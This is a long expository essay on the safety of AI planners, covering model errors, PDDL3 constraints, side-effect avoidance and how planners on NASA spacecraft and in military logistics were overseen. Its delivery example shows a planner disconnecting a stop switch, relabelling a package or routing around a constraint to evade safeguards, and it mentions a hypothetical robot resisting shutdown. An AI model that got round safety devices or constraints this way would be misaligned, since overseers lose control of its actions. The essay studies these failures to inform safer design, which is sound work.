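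Replanning helps because new observations reveal where the agent really is. On Wall, Tian and colleagues stopped each search after 10 rounds. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and replanning once raised this to 88%. Replanning can be slow, though. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports 16 seconds of computation per robot action with its latent model, and four minutes with a model that generates video. Replanning also doesn't repair the model. If the delivery company replans after every step with the faulty file, then once truck 1 has reached B, some of the shortest plans begin by driving it back to A, because according to the file it will still be in B as well. Depending on how the planner breaks ties, it could send the truck back and forth forever, with the packages always six steps from delivery.

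A robot can correct its world model by practicing in the real world, but it also makes its mistakes there. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), 360 practice episodes on a real arm raised one planner's successes from 26 to 64 out of 120 trials.

Symbolic models can be repaired by hand, and good test cases make this easier. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives language models a flawed domain file, some plans that must work, and others that must fail at a particular action. The absurd delivery plan would be a good test of the second kind because it should fail at step 2. But someone has to notice the absurdity first, and *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), which had GPT-4 write PDDL models, warns that users may not think of a constraint until they read a finished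 plan that breaks it.

### Accidents and hidden harm

Most of these failures make a system less effective. The Doom agent died sooner, and the agent on Wall ended up in the wrong room. A plan to gain power over people has to work in the real world against people who resist, so a planner that chooses plans because its model overestimates how well they will work is poorly suited to the task. Such a planner can still cause serious accidents if it controls a vehicle or a power station. Inaccuracy is also a bad safeguard because developers are always trying to remove it.

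A model can also describe the goal correctly but miss a plan's side effects. The delivery company's seven-step plans use one driver for all three journeys, while an eight-step plan could share the work between two. If the journeys are long and the domain file has no limit on driving hours, A* will choose a plan that exhausts one driver, because the model leaves out that harm. The packages still arrive, so the plan counts as a success and nothing in the result will prompt anyone to correct the file.

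A dispatcher might still catch this, because every step names the truck and the dispatcher knows about driving hours. Review is much weaker if the reviewer relies on the planner's own predictions. On Wall, the predicted end of every failing plan but one looked as realistic as a real image, measured by distance from the training data. Tian and colleagues tried several ways to tell failing plans from working ones without carrying them out, and none scored above 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

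The optimizer's curse can even make a safety check misleading. Suppose that 1,000 plans would each do 3 units of harm, and that the model's estimates have a standard error of 1 unit. If the planner picks the plan with the least predicted harm, that prediction will average about −0.2 units, which looks like no harm at all. The reviewer then sees the plan whose harm the model underestimates most, even though no one tried to deceive them. A second model with independent errors would predict 3 units of harm for that plan on average.

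Many automatic safety checks themselves depend on a world model, so they can miss dangers that the model omits or gets wrong. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) proposes searching a domain model for plans that reach the goal but break a safety rule. This can expose a dangerous plan before any planner finds it, but only if the domain model describes the danger. Safety filters for robots, which override actions that they predict will lead to harm, have the same weakness when they use a learned model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a model that had no training data on a certain failure and predicted that the robot would jump from the failure to a safe state. A filter that relied on this prediction would not intervene.

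*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing the model's predictions with what the robot observes, and making the safety filter more pessimistic when they differ. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines how cautious filters can also refuse safe actions. If a model represents a safe situation and a dangerous one in the same way, the filter has to refuse both or allow both. In that paper's comparison, the filter that refused the fewest safe actions used a separate network to represent safety instead of sharing the planner's representation.

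## Can a planning language say what a plan must not do?

The delivery company's goal covers only where the packages end up, so a plan that exhausts a driver or disables a safety device along the way still counts as a success. An obvious remedy is to give the planner a list of things to avoid, and Weld and Etzioni (1994) made an early attempt at this in *The First Law of Robotics*. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring a disk below 90% full deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

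### Don't disturb, and put things back

Weld and Etzioni defined two conditions that a user can attach to any goal. Under dont-disturb(C), no action in the plan may make C false. This protects only what is true at the start, so an agent told to keep files private need not fix a file that anyone can already read. Under restore(C), the plan may make C false for a while but must make it true again by the end. Dont-disturb takes priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over restore. The agent therefore refuses an order it can carry out only by destroying documents covered by dont-disturb, but accepts one that leaves a file uncompressed when restore covers its compression.

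Whenever the planner considers adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb condition. If an effect threatens a condition, the planner has four possible responses:

- Disavow the threat, if the effect was already true at the start and so changes nothing.
- Confront it, if the effect occurs only in some circumstances, by planning to prevent those circumstances.
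- Evade it, if the condition can hold in another way. When every document must either exist or be on tape, the planner can copy a document to tape and then delete it.
- Refuse to add the action, and look for another way to reach the goal.

The comparison takes little time. For restore, the planner first finds a plan that reaches the goal, then adds whatever clean-up steps it can.

In the delivery problem with the stop switch, whether the planner can disconnect the stop depends on which fact the user protects. If the user requires "stop disconnected" to stay false, the planner cannot use the disconnect action, because that action always makes the fact true. Suppose the user instead protects "dispatch enabled", perhaps assuming that trucks are safe as long as they work. Loading package 2 threatens this fact only while the stop is connected, so the planner confronts the threat by disconnecting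 the stop. Restore has a different weakness. If the model also includes an action for reconnecting the stop, the planner can disconnect it, deliver the packages and reconnect it as a ninth step.

Weld and Etzioni listed several cases that their method could not handle. Some goals legitimately use up resources, and finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every plan. An agent that was also forbidden to allow harm through inaction might spend all its time looking for danger, or tidy up while its user was still working. The method also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state and that nothing but the agent changes the world.

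### Constraints in PDDL3

Planning researchers added rules of this kind to their standard notation for the 2006 planning competition. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, introduced trajectory constraints, which apply to the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. These are the main ones:

| Constraint | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | Truck 2 stays in A |
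| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | Truck 1 passes through C |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | Truck 1 visits B no more than once |
| sometime-before φ ψ | If φ is ever true, ψ was true in an earlier state | Truck 1 enters C only after picking up package 1 |
| sometime-after φ ψ | Whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later | If truck 1 goes to B, it later returns to A |
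| within t φ | φ becomes true by time t | Package 1 reaches A within four steps |

The constraint in the last row rules out every seven-step plan for the original problem, because none of them brings package 1 home before step 6. The plan then needs two separate round trips, which take eight steps.

A modeller can put constraints in the task file for one problem or in the domain file for every problem in that domain. Gerevini and Long suggested the domain file for safety conditions and operating procedures, such as the flight rules for a spacecraft. "Always" is slightly stricter than dont-disturb because it also applies to the initial state. If somebody has already disconnected the stop, requiring it to always be connected makes the problem unsolvable, while a dont-disturb condition has no effect.

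A valid plan must satisfy every hard constraint. It may violate soft constraints, which PDDL3 calls preferences, but each violation adds a penalty, set by the modeller, to the plan's score. Suppose getting police clearance for package 2 takes four actions and disconnecting the stop takes one, so the shortest plan has 11 steps with clearance and eight without. If the planner minimises steps plus penalties and the penalty for disconnecting the stop is 2, it still disconnects the stop, because 8 + 2 is less than 11. With a penalty of 4, it gets clearance instead, but it would go back to disconnecting the stop if clearance took two more steps.

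Gerevini and Long recognised that a suitable weight can be hard to find, since it has to exceed anything the planner could save by violating the preference. They suggested a score that avoids the problem. For the delivery company, with steps in place of time, the planner would minimise

V + 1 − 1/(number of steps),

where V is 1 if the plan disconnects the stop and 0 otherwise. The part that depends on length is always less than 1, so a plan that leaves the stop alone beats any plan that disconnects it, however long it is. But if every valid plan disconnects the stop, the planner still returns one. Only a hard constraint can make it return nothing.

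### How an ordinary planner can obey a constraint

These constraints are a small part of temporal logic, which computer scientists use to describe how things change over time. For example, "sometime-after φ ψ" is equivalent to "always, if φ, then sometime ψ". Standard temporal logic describes endless sequences of states, but plans end, so planning researchers use a version for finite sequences. With this version, a planner can't satisfy "sometime" by postponing it forever, and "always" covers only the states up to the end of the plan.

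Most planners can't read constraints, but a separate program can compile them away by rewriting the problem with extra preconditions, facts and goals. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) describes a compiler called TCORE that does this. For each action, TCORE works out what has to be true beforehand for a condition to be true afterwards, an operation called regression. A fact is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false.

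To enforce "always φ", TCORE adds the result of the regression to each action's preconditions, so that no action can make φ false. Other constraints depend on what was true earlier in the plan, so TCORE adds facts to record it. For "sometime-before φ ψ", it adds a fact, "seen ψ", that becomes true when an action makes ψ true. It then blocks every action that would make φ true before "seen ψ" is true. For "sometime φ", it adds a fact that records whether φ has been true yet, and makes that fact part of the goal. Bonassi and colleagues prove that the rewritten problem has a solution exactly when the original does.

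They tested the method on 416 problems, allowing half an hour for each. TCORE, together with the planner LAMA, solved 311, and the best of five rival systems solved 235. TCORE had trouble with problems that have very many ground actions, because it rewrites each one separately. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rewriting the general action definitions before specific objects are substituted into them. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the prohibition into the search, using a planner that learns as it searches which states lead inevitably to a forbidden condition. Such tools may be better than their uptake suggests, as Planning.wiki, a reference site for PDDL, rates the use of constraints as low.

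Compilation can also reveal a hidden subgoal. If the modeller requires "dispatch enabled" to always be true, regression adds a precondition to loading package 2 that either the package is not on the watch list or the stop is disconnected. No action can change the watch list, so only disconnecting the stop can satisfy this precondition. The constraint does not rule out any valid plan for bringing both packages to A, but it makes "stop disconnected" an explicit precondition. LAMA's method for finding landmarks, which missed it before, would now find it.

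### Forbidding the planner to disconnect the stop

The direct way to protect the stop is a hard constraint:

```
(:constraints (always (not (stop-disconnected))))
```

The disconnect action always violates this, so compilation gives it a precondition that is never true. The planner can now reach only 100 of the problem's 380 states. Package 2 is in A in none of them, and the planner reports that no plan exists. This is a good result, because the dispatcher learns that the order conflicts with the rule and can take the matter to the police. (In a much larger problem, the planner might run out of time before it could rule out every plan, and the dispatcher would learn less.)

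Suppose the modeller later adds an action for replacing damaged labels. The stop works by reading labels, and a new label has a number that is not on the watch list:

```
(:action relabel
  :parameters (?p - package)
  :effect (not (on-watch-list ?p)))
```

The planner immediately finds a plan that relabels package 2 before loading it, so the stop never triggers. The shortest plans have eight steps and there are 24 of them, both the same as when the planner could disconnect the stop. Every one obeys the constraint, because the stop stays connected throughout.

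AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. When someone forbids the plan a search would have chosen, the search often returns a similar plan that the prohibition doesn't quite cover. Here, relabelling the package has the same useful effect as disconnecting the stop.

The modeller could forbid relabelling too, but somebody might then add another action that defeats the stop. It is usually better to forbid the outcome the stop is meant to prevent. For example, the modeller could require that in every state, either package 2 is in C or the trucks cannot drive. This rules out disconnecting the stop, relabelling the package and any other action that lets a truck drive away with it.

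Even this constraint has a gap. Suppose the company hires a bicycle courier who can carry packages between cities, and the modeller adds an action for that. The planner can bring package 1 home, load package 2 to set off the stop, unload it again and give it to the courier. Package 2 then leaves C while the trucks can't drive, as the constraint requires. The planner has set off a safety device in order to make the plan valid.

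In a file this small, a careful reader could find both loopholes by checking every action that affects the packages or the stop. Loopholes are harder to avoid when the model has too many actions for anyone to list all the ways to produce an effect. A prohibition is therefore most reliable in the narrow domains where planners are already fairly safe.

### Avoiding side effects that nobody named

One response is to stop listing harms and penalise side effects in general. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), define three kinds:

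- A fluent side effect is a fact that differs between the start and the end of the plan, although the goal did not ask for the change. ("Fluent" is a technical term for a fact that can change.)
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards.
- A policy side effect occurs when another agent's existing way of reaching a goal no longer works, even if a different way would.

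Their main example has a robot truck that leaks oil on every square it crosses. A beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood, a raccoon wants to reach a fountain, and neither can cross oil. Oil along the truck's direct route to its factory blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and if it cleans the right ones, it blocks only one goal.

Klassen and colleagues compile this into an ordinary planning problem in which some actions have costs. After the plan reaches its goal, the planner must record whether each protected item has survived. Recording a loss adds to the plan's cost, so the lowest-cost plan is the one that does the least damage. To check whether another agent can still reach a goal, the planner saves a copy of the final state, lets that agent try, and then restores the copy for the next test.

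They tested 12 problems, two of which repeat another with irrelevant objects added. Adding up their results for the other ten gives these totals:

| What the planner minimises | Changed facts | Other agents' plans broken (of 52) | Other agents' goals blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Broken plans | | 11 | |
| Blocked goals | | | 1 |

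The number of changed facts was a poor measure of harm. Using it reduced the truck's changes from 17 to 13, but the animals still lost all three goals. In another problem, it led the planner to block a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Protecting other agents' goals worked much better, but those searches took 14 to 97 seconds, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning.

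This approach would not keep the stop switch connected when every valid plan disconnects it, because side effects only add to a plan's cost. All three measures also apply only to the state after the plan ends. A planner that can reconnect the switch could disconnect it, move the package and then reconnect it, leaving the package's old location as the only changed fact to penalise.

The model also has to represent a harm before the planner can count it. Klassen and colleagues point out that a planner can't avoid breaking a vase if its model doesn't distinguish a broken vase from a whole one. Hand-written models often lack such details. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise suggest that models learned from data may contain many more facts, which could help planners detect side effects users had not considered. They also warn that learned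 models could threaten safety.

### Can language models write the constraints?

Few dispatchers know PDDL, so a language model might translate their rules into it. Plain goals are fairly easy to translate, but constraints seem to be harder. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, report that every model they tested translated goals correctly more than 92% of the time.

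In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), Huang, Mohan and colleagues added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems. Some models wrote plans directly, while others wrote formal descriptions for a solver. The extra sentence often halved the share of correct plans, and even the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, did about 30% worse. PDDL3 was designed for constraints, yet models did worse with it than with ordinary PDDL, mainly because they made more syntax errors. When the models could revise their code after error messages, most of the remaining errors concerned meaning, such as leaving out a fact that the constraint needed. For instance, a limit on driving hours needs new facts to track the hours, because constraints on the existing facts can't express it.

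Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, tested whether models understand household safety rules, such as turning off a stove after using it. Each model translated the rules into temporal logic, and a program checked whether its formula was logically equivalent to the correct one. The models also wrote plans under such rules and carried out tasks in a simulated home:

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe simulated actions |
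|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 90% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 91% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85% | 97% | 35% |

Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact rates are probably out of date and matter less than the kind of error. Almost every formula had correct syntax, so a planner would have accepted the wrong ones. If a model translates "never disconnect the stop" as "the stop must be connected at the end", a plan validator will approve a plan that disconnects it for most of the journey. A person who reads the formula may notice the mistake, but not if they asked for a translation because they can't read formulas.

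The last column comes from a broader set of tests than the others, so the table shows the drop from safe plans to safe actions only roughly. Still, Zhan and colleagues found hazards that no check of the written plan could catch, such as a robot putting a phone down where it might get wet. The plan named the objects to move but not their exact positions.

A hard constraint guarantees only that a plan obeys it in the model, and it covers only the facts that someone thought to name. Even a correctly translated constraint can fail if the model is wrong about those facts. Suppose the company requires truck 2 to stay in A at all times, but uses the faulty domain file, which still lists a truck as being in every city it has left. The planner can then send truck 2 to B and C, and the validator will approve the plan.

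## How have planners on spacecraft been overseen?

When a planner on a distant spacecraft keeps changing its schedule, the spacecraft may carry out a new version before engineers on Earth see it. The engineers therefore can't check every plan in advance, as a dispatcher at the delivery company can by reading all seven steps before a truck moves. NASA first let a planner control a spacecraft without this advance check in 1999. Missions since then have differed in how much they relied on human review, on limits to what the planner could change, and on fault protection, the separate software that halts an activity when something goes wrong.

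### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, a group of programs called Remote Agent took control of the probe Deep Space 1 as an experiment. Operators gave it goals for a set period instead of detailed commands. A planner chose and scheduled activities to meet the goals, and an executive turned the schedule into commands. A third program, Livingstone, compared the spacecraft's readings with a model of its parts to work out what had failed.

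Remote Agent ran for nearly a day and handled a simulated instrument failure. On the morning of 18 May, it did not switch off the ion engine when the team expected. SpaceDaily reported that the component that issues commands had stopped while other parts kept running, and that the spacecraft was safe.

The cause was a timing error between two parts of the program that were exchanging information, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). In a typical bug of this kind, one process checks for news, finds none and sleeps until a signal wakes it. If the signal comes between the check and the sleep, the process misses it and may wait forever. The team judged that it was safe to continue without a fix, asked for a new plan and let Remote Agent fly the probe for six more hours. JPL presented the episode as a show of the software's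 strength because Remote Agent had supplied a list of possible causes, but that description is generous, since the program had stopped giving commands.

Early in development, researchers translated part of Remote Agent's executive into the input language of SPIN, a model checker. SPIN works through the different orders in which parallel processes can take their steps, including orders too rare to turn up in ordinary tests. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* describes five previously unknown errors, one of which exposed a major design flaw. A bug identical to one of the five, but in a different part of the system, later stopped Remote Agent 96 million kilometres from Earth. NASA went on to use model checking more widely, and *Mars Code* (2014) describes how it helps to find such errors in rover software.

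The error was in the executive, the code that carried out the plan, so neither tighter limits on the planner's plans nor a plan validator would have helped. People on the ground noticed the problem, and they had time to think about it because the probe was cruising through empty space. If the executive had stopped during a landing, a signal from Earth would have taken more than five minutes to arrive, which would probably have been too late.

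### MAPGEN and Earth Observing-1

NASA's next major use of planning software kept the planner on Earth. From 2004, engineers used MAPGEN (Mixed-Initiative Activity Plan Generator) to plan each day's activities for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Scientists requested more observations than a rover could make in a day, and MAPGEN fitted them into a schedule that respected limits on time and energy. An engineer could drag an activity to a different time, and the software would move others to keep the plan consistent. People then turned the finished plan into commands and checked them before transmission. A poor plan could waste a rover's day, but MAPGEN could not send commands, so safety depended mostly on human review.

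The Autonomous Sciencecraft software on the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) gave its planner more freedom. It examined images on board for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods. If it found one, a planner called CASPER could change the schedule to take another look, without waiting for ground controllers. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) explains that CASPER keeps modifying an existing plan as the spacecraft's state and goals change, instead of planning from scratch each time.

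CASPER could decide which targets to point the camera at and when, but people had defined the activities and the rules for combining them. Engineers also put safety checks in the executive and in the EO-1 satellite's older flight software, so these checks could still catch a mistake in CASPER's model. Before relying on CASPER, they tested it with typical, extreme and random values for quantities it could not predict exactly. EO-1 orbited the Earth, where operators could step in fairly soon, and a bad decision usually meant only a missed picture.

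### What Perseverance's planner may change

The rover Perseverance followed a timetable from Earth for more than two years after it landed on Mars in February 2021. The ground team fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period. Nobody can predict exactly how long a drive will take or how cold a motor will be, so the team allowed generous margins. On the earlier rover Curiosity, activities had used 28% less than predicted on average, which left time and energy unused.

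On 5 October 2023, the mission handed the timetable to a program on the rover called On Board Planner. Two JPL engineers, Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, describe how it divides the work with people on the ground:

| | People on Earth | On Board Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Define up to 100 and rank them | Leaves out any that do not fit |
| Timing | Set the window in which each may run | Chooses the start time and changes it if necessary |
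| Order | State which activities depend on others | Chooses any order the rules allow |
| Energy | Set battery and power limits | Decides when the rover sleeps and wakes |
| Heating | Supply the temperature tables | Decides when heating starts |

People choose nearly all of On Board Planner's actions in advance, so it is closer to a scheduler than to the classical planner that routes the delivery trucks. It adds some actions itself, such as warming a motor before a drive, but it cannot create a new scientific activity or change the commands inside an existing one.

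The rover's planner uses a deliberately simple search. It takes activities in order of priority, puts each in the first suitable time slot it finds and never moves it afterwards. Suppose the most important activity takes an hour and can run at any time between 10 and 12, while another also takes an hour but must run between 10 and 11. If the planner starts the first at 10, it drops the second, although starting the first at 11 would have made room for both. The designers accepted such losses because the rover's processor runs at only 133 megahertz and is also needed for other tasks. They could also prove that the search always finishes, and the ground team can take the order of the search into account when it writes a plan. A weak search can therefore make a planner easier to oversee, although game engines were harmless for a different reason.

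A second program checks the schedule against actual conditions. If a motor is colder than forecast, this program can extend the heating and delay the drive. If the delay becomes too long, it vetoes the activity, and the planner has to reschedule it. Replanning from new observations makes up for bad forecasts, as it did on the Wall task, but neither program can correct a limit that the ground team got wrong.

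One of the On Board Planner's rules departs from the closed-world assumption. Suppose activity B may run only if activity X is not on the schedule, but X does not exist in the current plan or the two before it. The planner treats B's condition as unmet and does not run B. Under the closed-world assumption, "X is on the schedule" would be false, so B could run. Under the planner's rule, a wrong reference in a plan makes the rover do less than intended, which is usually the safer mistake.

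### A planner that switches off its own computer

Perseverance uses more power than it generates whenever its main computer is awake. On Board Planner runs on that computer and schedules the rover's naps, so it regularly plans its own shutdown. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot would resist being shut down, but a nap saves the rover energy for later activities, and the planner resumes when the computer wakes.

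On Board Planner also schedules wake-ups, because most activities need the computer. Having the computer awake is therefore an instrumental subgoal of many of its plans, somewhat like a small survival drive. The subgoal appears only when an activity on the list requires it, and none of the possible activities could stop people from replacing the planner. In November 2023 the mission went back to the old fixed timetable for about three weeks, while Mars was on the far side of the Sun.

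One of the five possible explanations for why planners are harmless was that they lack a model of themselves. On Board Planner has a partial one, since it represents the power state of the machine it runs on, and this has not made it harder to switch off. But it has no model of its operators or their reasons for switching it off, so it is still far from Omohundro's robot.

### Testing and trial runs

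On Board Planner can damage the rover, for example by draining the battery or using a motor that is too cold. It works directly with the software for heating, sleep, communication and fault protection. It reschedules after so many kinds of event that nobody could list every schedule it might produce. Parjan and Gaines describe a test campaign that divided the planner's behaviour into 154 requirements and covered them with 32 sets of tests.

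In one test, an engineer forced activity A to fail. Activity C could run only if A succeeded, so the planner dropped C. Activity D could run if C had finished or was not on the schedule, and activity E depended on D in the same way, so both still ran. The team tested these dependencies because it planned to use them for real drives, where one failure should not cancel the rest of the day. Engineers also adapted plans that the rover had already carried out and ran them in simulation with the planner in control.

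The testing campaign found 57 anomalies, and several of the critical ones concerned heating. Engineers fixed some anomalies in the software and dealt with others by adding a rule for the people who write the plans. The program had errors even though it had a narrow domain, a simple search and expert designers. These features do not guarantee good behaviour, but they did help to make the testing manageable.

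*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes how JPL then introduced the planner in stages. The team ran rehearsals on a nearly identical rover on Earth in 2022 and three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023. More than 150 staff completed a training course before regular use began. The first release mostly saved energy, and only the second could use the saved energy for optional activities the same day.

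By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days, and its scheduler had run 10,688 times, or about 28 times for each plan from Earth. The rover therefore acted on thousands of schedules that no person had seen in advance. Chien reports very few anomalies in flight, none of which forced a return to the old method. In a second talk, *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) gives a total of more than 700 days by December 2025. Most of this evidence comes from the people who built the planner, but a serious failure on a multibillion-dollar rover would be hard to hide.

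For On Board Planner, people therefore review the activities, the limits and the code in advance and no longer check each schedule. The limits are then the main safeguard, because they restrict every schedule the planner can produce to approved activities within approved windows. Fault protection covers cases where a forecast or a limit turns out to be wrong.

### How much the planner helped

The planner increased the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). Before the planner's release, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* estimated that the planner could cut energy use by up to 20% and complete some kinds of science campaign in 25% fewer days. These figures measure different things, and the earlier ones were upper limits or possibilities,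 so comparing them does not show that the planner fell short of its designers' expectations.

Some of the gain comes from optional activities, which run only if there is energy to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96% of these activities succeeded and that they added about 7.7% to the rover's activities. Chien considers it more valuable that a rover that ends the day with more charge needs fewer days of rest to recharge, so a long series of observations finishes sooner. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) also reports a large fall in idle time.

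Smaller margins can also make a schedule more fragile. If a drive has to start by a certain time, the spare time in the old timetable might have absorbed a delay in the activity before it. With On Board Planner, the ground team may have to set a cutoff for the earlier activity to protect the drive, because the planner uses only the ranking and constraints it is given, and these may understate the drive's importance.

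### Routes from a general AI model

On Board Planner decides when Perseverance drives, but not where. People normally plan the route by placing waypoints on images of the terrain. For drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL engineers had Anthropic's model Claude plan the route instead. Claude's knowledge covers far more than rovers, so the exercise tests a system with broad knowledge but narrow outputs.

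The engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then examined orbital images and slope maps, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and proposed a route. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, it built the route in ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised it. Its output was a set of waypoints in the rover's command language, which left it far less room to cause harm than an open-ended conversation would.

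The engineers then ran the commands on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. The two drives made up about 1% of the distance it had covered by then, so they are a demonstration that provides little evidence of safety.

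JPL describes the route as the AI's work, without input from human route planners, but people changed it before the rover used it. Pictures from ground level, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. Anthropic describes the changes as minor. But sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009, and a simulation can check only the terrain in its model, so it might not have revealed a problem that was visible only from the ground.

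After review, Perseverance's navigation program, AutoNav, provides a further check. It maps the ground ahead and steers the rover around hazards between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternative paths that the rover considered on 10 December. In the mode that avoids hazards automatically, AutoNav also keeps the rover out of zones that human planners have marked as forbidden. The rover has covered about three quarters of its distance in this mode, according to figures in *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). In another mode, the rover stops for a hazard instead of steering around it. *AI for Science* (Mercer, 2026) illustrates an example from June 2021, when the rover stopped in front of a rock.

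The lower layers matter because human planners make mistakes too. In autumn 2024, planners chose a route up a slope called Summerland Trail, which seemed easy given its appearance and moderate steepness. The route had passed human review, but the ground was so loose that the wheels slipped badly. Fault protection automatically stopped several drives when the slip exceeded its limit, even though the team had already raised that limit. The planners then found a rockier way up.

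People sometimes switch these protections off. Perseverance measures its progress by tracking features in successive images, and a drive normally stops if the measurement keeps failing. In late 2024, the rover crossed ground so bland that this happened on two drives. For the next drive, the human planners disabled the automatic stop and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew the rover could still free itself if its wheels spun for that distance without moving it forward, and the ground was firm. The measurements failed for the first 26 metres and then recovered. Disabling the safeguard was reasonable here because the human planners understood why it existed. A classical planner whose domain file included an action for disabling the stop would use it whenever that made the plan shorter.

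Human review also depends on having enough experienced reviewers. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the rover's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, shrinking it by 53%, and that the mission could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts. The engineers who worked with Claude estimate that it could halve the time it takes to plan a route, which would help a smaller team. Anthropic says operators would also need less training. The drivers who spotted the sand ripples had learned to read Martian terrain by planning routes themselves, and their successors may get less of that practice.

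## How have planners in military logistics been overseen?

Perseverance's ground team defines at most 100 activities for each plan, but a plan for moving an army overseas can list 40,000 movements, far too many for anyone to study one by one. In late 1990, the US military began to manage such plans with DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. During the 1991 Gulf War, DART helped staff edit plans and simulated what would happen if the military carried them out. It did not write the plans, though people often cite it as the great early success of AI planning.

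### What a deployment plan contains

The US military keeps the details of a deployment in a database. Each record covers a unit, a shipment of supplies or a group of replacement personnel, and lists the number of passengers, the cargo weight, the starting point, the departure and arrival ports and the final destination. It also lists several dates, including when the load will be ready, the latest day it should reach the arrival port and the day it is needed at the destination. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) describes a plan with about 7,000 records as medium-sized.

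Such a plan already specifies what should go where, and when. It is harder to tell whether there are enough ships, aircraft and port facilities to meet the dates. To check, a human planner entered into DART which ships, aircraft and ports were available and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. DART then ran a simulation to estimate when each load would arrive. The planner could change dates or priorities and run the simulation again.

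Suppose a shipment should reach port by day 10, but the simulation predicts day 12. The planner might find another ship or delay something less urgent. By 1992, DART also had a command that replaced the latest acceptable date with the feasible date from the simulation. The shipment would no longer count as late, although it would still arrive on day 12. The program could not determine whether the two-day delay mattered, so the person using the command had to know.

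The simulation worked on a copy of the plan. Only DART's editor could change the original, and it kept a history of changes. Staff could select a group of records, such as every unit using a certain port, and change them together. Ready-made searches found common mistakes, including dates in the wrong order, flights assigned cargo too large to fly, and units with more passengers than they were supposed to have.

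With earlier systems, staff often waited days between running a simulation and changing the plan. Berliner and colleagues estimate that with DART the wait was minutes. The estimate comes from people close to the project, not a controlled comparison, but the change was probably large because the older systems ran on shared mainframes and were awkward to use.

DART was required to let staff edit and refine a medium-sized plan within six hours. That leaves about three seconds per record for one person, or 18 seconds if six people share the work. Even in 1992, staff could not read everything, so they had to rely on the simulation, the searches for errors and their own sense of which records mattered.

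### Did DART repay 30 years of research?

According to a popular story, DART saved so much money in the Gulf War that it repaid everything DARPA, the US defence research agency, had spent on AI in three decades. The story appears in several sources from the 1990s:

- AAAI (1994), the American association of AI researchers, wrote in a footnote that Victor Reis, a former director of the agency, "was subsequently quoted as saying" that DART justified its entire investment in AI.
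- The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, from the same year, said that DART had "reportedly more than offset" 30 years of the agency's spending on AI research.
- Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cited the Commerce Department but left out "reportedly" and extended the claim to all US government investment in AI.
- Waltz, in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the claim to DARPA itself.

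None of these accounts gives a figure for DART's savings or explains how anyone calculated them. The sum would have to be large. The Commerce Department put Defense Department funding for AI research at about $125 million a year between 1989 and 1994, and even five years at that rate would come to $625 million.

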